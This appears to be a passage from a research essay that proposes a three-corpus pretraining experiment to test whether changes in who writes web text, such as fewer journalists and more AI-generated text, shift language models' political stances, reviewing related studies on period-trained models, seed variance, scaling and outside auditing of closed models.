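Training each model from scratch costs more than adapting an existing one, but it gives a cleaner comparison. The yearly models in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) start from a 1999 model and add later text step by step, so each retains what it learned from earlier years. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on books from 1750 to 1940. A modern model adapted to text from 1750 to 1820 still completed a sentence with a car-related sense of the word "pound", while the model trained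 only on those books ranked that completion as very unlikely. Extra pretraining, which Waight and colleagues used to study Chinese state media, can show that a kind of text has an effect, but the adapted model still reflects its original training.

Post-training can also bring back modern text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913. They warn that ordinary post-training examples would reintroduce modern language and perspectives, so they built their own from historical documents.

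The closest precedent for a controlled comparison is a pair of 13-billion-parameter models with the same design. One, talkie, was trained on text published before 1931, and the other, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, was trained on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb. *Introducing talkie* reports that talkie did worse on standard tests, even after its developers removed questions that made no sense in 1930. They suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain the remaining gap. Two corpora can therefore differ in important ways besides their dates, even when the model design and the amount of computation are the same.

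A model trained on old text isn't a stand-in for the people of the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that only some writing survives in archives and that digitization adds further biases. Crawling and filtering select web text in a similar way. Still, strong prejudices in a corpus can reach the model. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a model trained on Polish text from before 1918 continued a period phrase about Jews with a hostile stereotype, though the evidence is only a few samples.

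### Models adapted to news outlets

Earlier research linked models' answers to specific publishers. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues adapted BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, to a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They turned poll questions into sentences with a missing word, such as one where either "necessary" or "unnecessary" could describe closing most businesses. They then divided the adapted model's probability for each word by the original model's to isolate the effect of the news.

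The adapted models' scores correlated at 0.46 with the answers of people who named that outlet as their main news source, compared with 0.27 for the original BERT. The scores still helped predict answers after the researchers accounted for age, education, race and gender, and they held up fairly well when the wording changed.

This suggests that an outlet's viewpoint measurably affects a model trained on its text. It doesn't show that the outlet persuaded its audience, since people also choose news that suits them. Adding the text at the end of training also exaggerates its effect, as in the Chinese state media experiment. To trace a shift to the writers, a study would need to track the source of the text, as Chu and colleagues did, and train models from scratch, as *DatedGPT* did.

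### An experiment with three corpora

The central question is whether a model trained on recent text would answer differently if the recent mix of writers had stayed as it used to be. Three corpora could test this:

| Corpus | When people wrote the text | Mix of writers |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2018 | 2018 |
| Late | 2026 | 2026 |
| Reweighted | 2026 | 2018 |

The year 2018 is a good starting point because it comes after Common Crawl's expansion in 2017 and before ChatGPT. Researchers would first label the writers in both years and then weight each group in the late text by its early share divided by its late share. In the earlier example, journalists fell from 40% to 25%, creators fell from 60% to 50%, and AI-generated text rose from nothing to 25%, so the weights would be 1.6 for journalists, 1.2 for creators and 0 for AI-generated text.

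All three corpora should contain the same number of tokens, and none should repeat text to reach that number, because repetition could itself affect the models. A reweighted corpus of 100 billion tokens would need 40 billion from journalists. If journalists write a quarter of the late text, the researchers would have to collect at least 160 billion tokens and leave out some of the text by other writers.

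They would then train several models on each corpus with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training text. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found that language modeling was largely stable across seeds. Measures of bias may be less stable. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models given the same post-training with different seeds sometimes had bias scores near zero and sometimes much higher. Averaging over seeds produced clearer patterns.

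The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose stance scores run from −1 to +1 and vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. With five seeds per corpus, the difference between two corpora has a standard error of about 0.019. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.09 but not one of 0.02. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 18 seeds per corpus.

A university could afford this experiment. Each *DatedGPT* pretraining run took about 2,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip from 2020, so training on three corpora with five random seeds each would take about 30,000 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $60,000. Labeling the writers accurately might well be harder than training the models.

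Every model would then go through identical post-training. Yan and colleagues wrote separate instruction examples for each year, which makes sense for forecasting but would add an unwanted difference between the models here. Two versions of post-training would be useful, one that teaches only general skills and one that also trains for political balance. Testing each model before and after would show which differences survive post-training.

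### Which results would support the hypothesis?

The hypothesis is that a change in the mix of writers changes a model's values. The key test compares the late models with the reweighted models, because their text comes from the same year and differs only in who wrote it. In an invented example, the average stance on limiting rents is −0.10 for the early models, +0.02 for the late models and −0.07 for the reweighted models. Restoring the old mix of writers removes 0.09 of the total shift of 0.12, so the mix accounts for 75% of the shift.

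| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The reweighted models differ from the late ones and are close to the early ones | The mix of writers caused most of the shift |
| The reweighted models match the late ones, and both differ from the early ones | Something else caused the shift, such as events or changes in what each group writes |
| The late and early models match, but the reweighted ones differ | The mix of writers had an effect, but another change canceled it out |
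| The models differ before post-training but not after | Post-training removed the effect |
| All the models match | There was no noticeable effect, or the test couldn't detect one |

The support would be stronger if the models' shifts matched predictions from the corpus. If the composition effect makes the late text more favorable to landlords on an issue, the late models should be more favorable to landlords on that issue than the reweighted models are, and the reverse should hold where the effect makes the text less favorable. A match across dozens of issues would be hard to explain by chance.

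To refute the hypothesis, researchers should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.02, and use enough seeds to rule out anything larger, since a statistically insignificant difference isn't enough. They should also train a model on late text with all the journalists removed. If the test can't distinguish even that model from the others, a null result is weak evidence against the hypothesis. If it can, and the late and reweighted models differ by no more than 0.02 before post-training, the hypothesis fails for models of that size and for the issues tested. If the models match only after post-training, that would mean the base model changes but the assistant doesn't.

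### Public opinion, events and topics

Public opinion changes, and a late model should reflect that. The design accounts for this because the late and reweighted corpora both contain opinions from 2026. If journalists and creators have both become more favorable to rent limits, both sets of models can learn that. Someone who compared only early and late models would wrongly attribute this shift to the change in who writes.

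Topics are harder to control for. If journalists write more about courts and creators more about technology, giving journalists more weight also adds text about courts. Researchers can avoid this by reweighting within each topic, so that housing, for example, keeps its share of the later corpus but has the mix of writers from the earlier one. However, a topic may get less coverage because it lost reporters, and this adjustment would hide that effect. Running the experiment with and without the adjustment would show how much of the shift comes from topics. For a topic with no early text, such as a policy introduced in 2025, researchers would have to borrow the mix of writers from a related topic.

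The weights above also make two changes at once, restoring journalists' share and removing AI-generated text. A further corpus could keep AI-generated text at 25% and restore the old 40:60 ratio of journalists to creators, making journalists 30% of the total and creators 45%. Comparing it with the late corpus would isolate the effect of the shift from journalists to creators.

The hardest problem is that reweighting, like repeating text, can't supply reporting that nobody did. It would mostly give more weight to the newspapers that survived and allow crawling. To address this, researchers could also run the experiment in reverse, taking the 2018 text, which includes the old local reporting, and reducing journalists' share to its 2026 level. Even this would probably understate the loss unless they specifically removed the kinds of newspaper that have since closed.

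### From small models to large ones

A result from models with 1.3 billion parameters may not hold for commercial models. Evidence about properties other than stance is moderately encouraging. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 corpora and compared the corpora in pairs. The corpus that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion about 80% of the time. But both sizes are tiny by commercial standards, and the study measured benchmark performance. A corpus that reliably improves answers to science questions might not affect stances as reliably.

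Training settings can affect how well small models predict the results of large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found only moderate agreement between small and large models' rankings of corpora at standard learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each step. The rank correlation was below 0.75, but it exceeded 0.92 when the small models were trained at much lower rates. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses the *PolyPythias* and *DataDecide* models to study social bias, comparing ten seeds of one model and 25 data recipes. Before paying for new models, researchers could test these for political stances to see whether changing the data affects those stances more than changing the seed.

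Repeating the three-corpus experiment at several sizes would be more informative than one large run. If the gap between the late and reweighted models stayed about the same from 400 million to 7 billion parameters, it would be reasonable to expect a similar gap in larger models. If the gap shrank steadily, small-model estimates of the risk would be too high. The talkie pair shows that a controlled comparison is feasible even at 13 billion parameters, though probably not with 18 seeds.

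### What outsiders can test

When a company doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders can narrow down how recent the data is, but they can't tell who wrote it. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests a model on events and looks for dates after which its scores drop. For Claude Sonnet 4, it found drops in February 2023 and December 2024. Anthropic gave January 2025 as the cutoff, while the model's own answer was April 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses the verb tense a model predicts after phrases such as "In 2021 there". Across 13 models with known cutoffs, its estimates were off by an average of 0.85 years. This method needs the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which many companies don't provide.

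Outsiders can also ask every new release the same questions. In Barmettler's study of 12 pairs of older and newer models, the newer model shifted one way politically in six pairs and the other way in six, so there was no consistent drift. Changes in post-training could still have hidden any effect the writers had.

A better approach is to compare subjects that have lost different amounts of reporting. Suppose outsiders turn off web search and ask an old and a new model about redevelopment in many towns. For towns that lost their newspaper between the models' training cutoffs, the share of answers that mention residents' objections falls from 40% to 28%. For similar towns that kept theirs, it falls from 41% to 37%. A change in post-training should affect both groups about equally, so the extra drop of 8 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of losing the newspaper. The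 towns would need to be alike in other ways, and the questions would have to be about recent projects, because the old newspapers' stories may still be in the training data. Models may know too little about small towns, so the comparison might have to use regions or industries instead.

These methods are most convincing when combined with experiments on open models. If an open model's answers changed when researchers changed the weight of each group of writers in its training data, and commercial models changed in the same direction on the same subjects, the mix of writers would be a plausible cause in both. Proving it for a commercial model would still require the company to run the experiment on its own data, or to let independent researchers do so. The company would need to publish only the weights it gave each group of writers and the models' answers, not the corpus.
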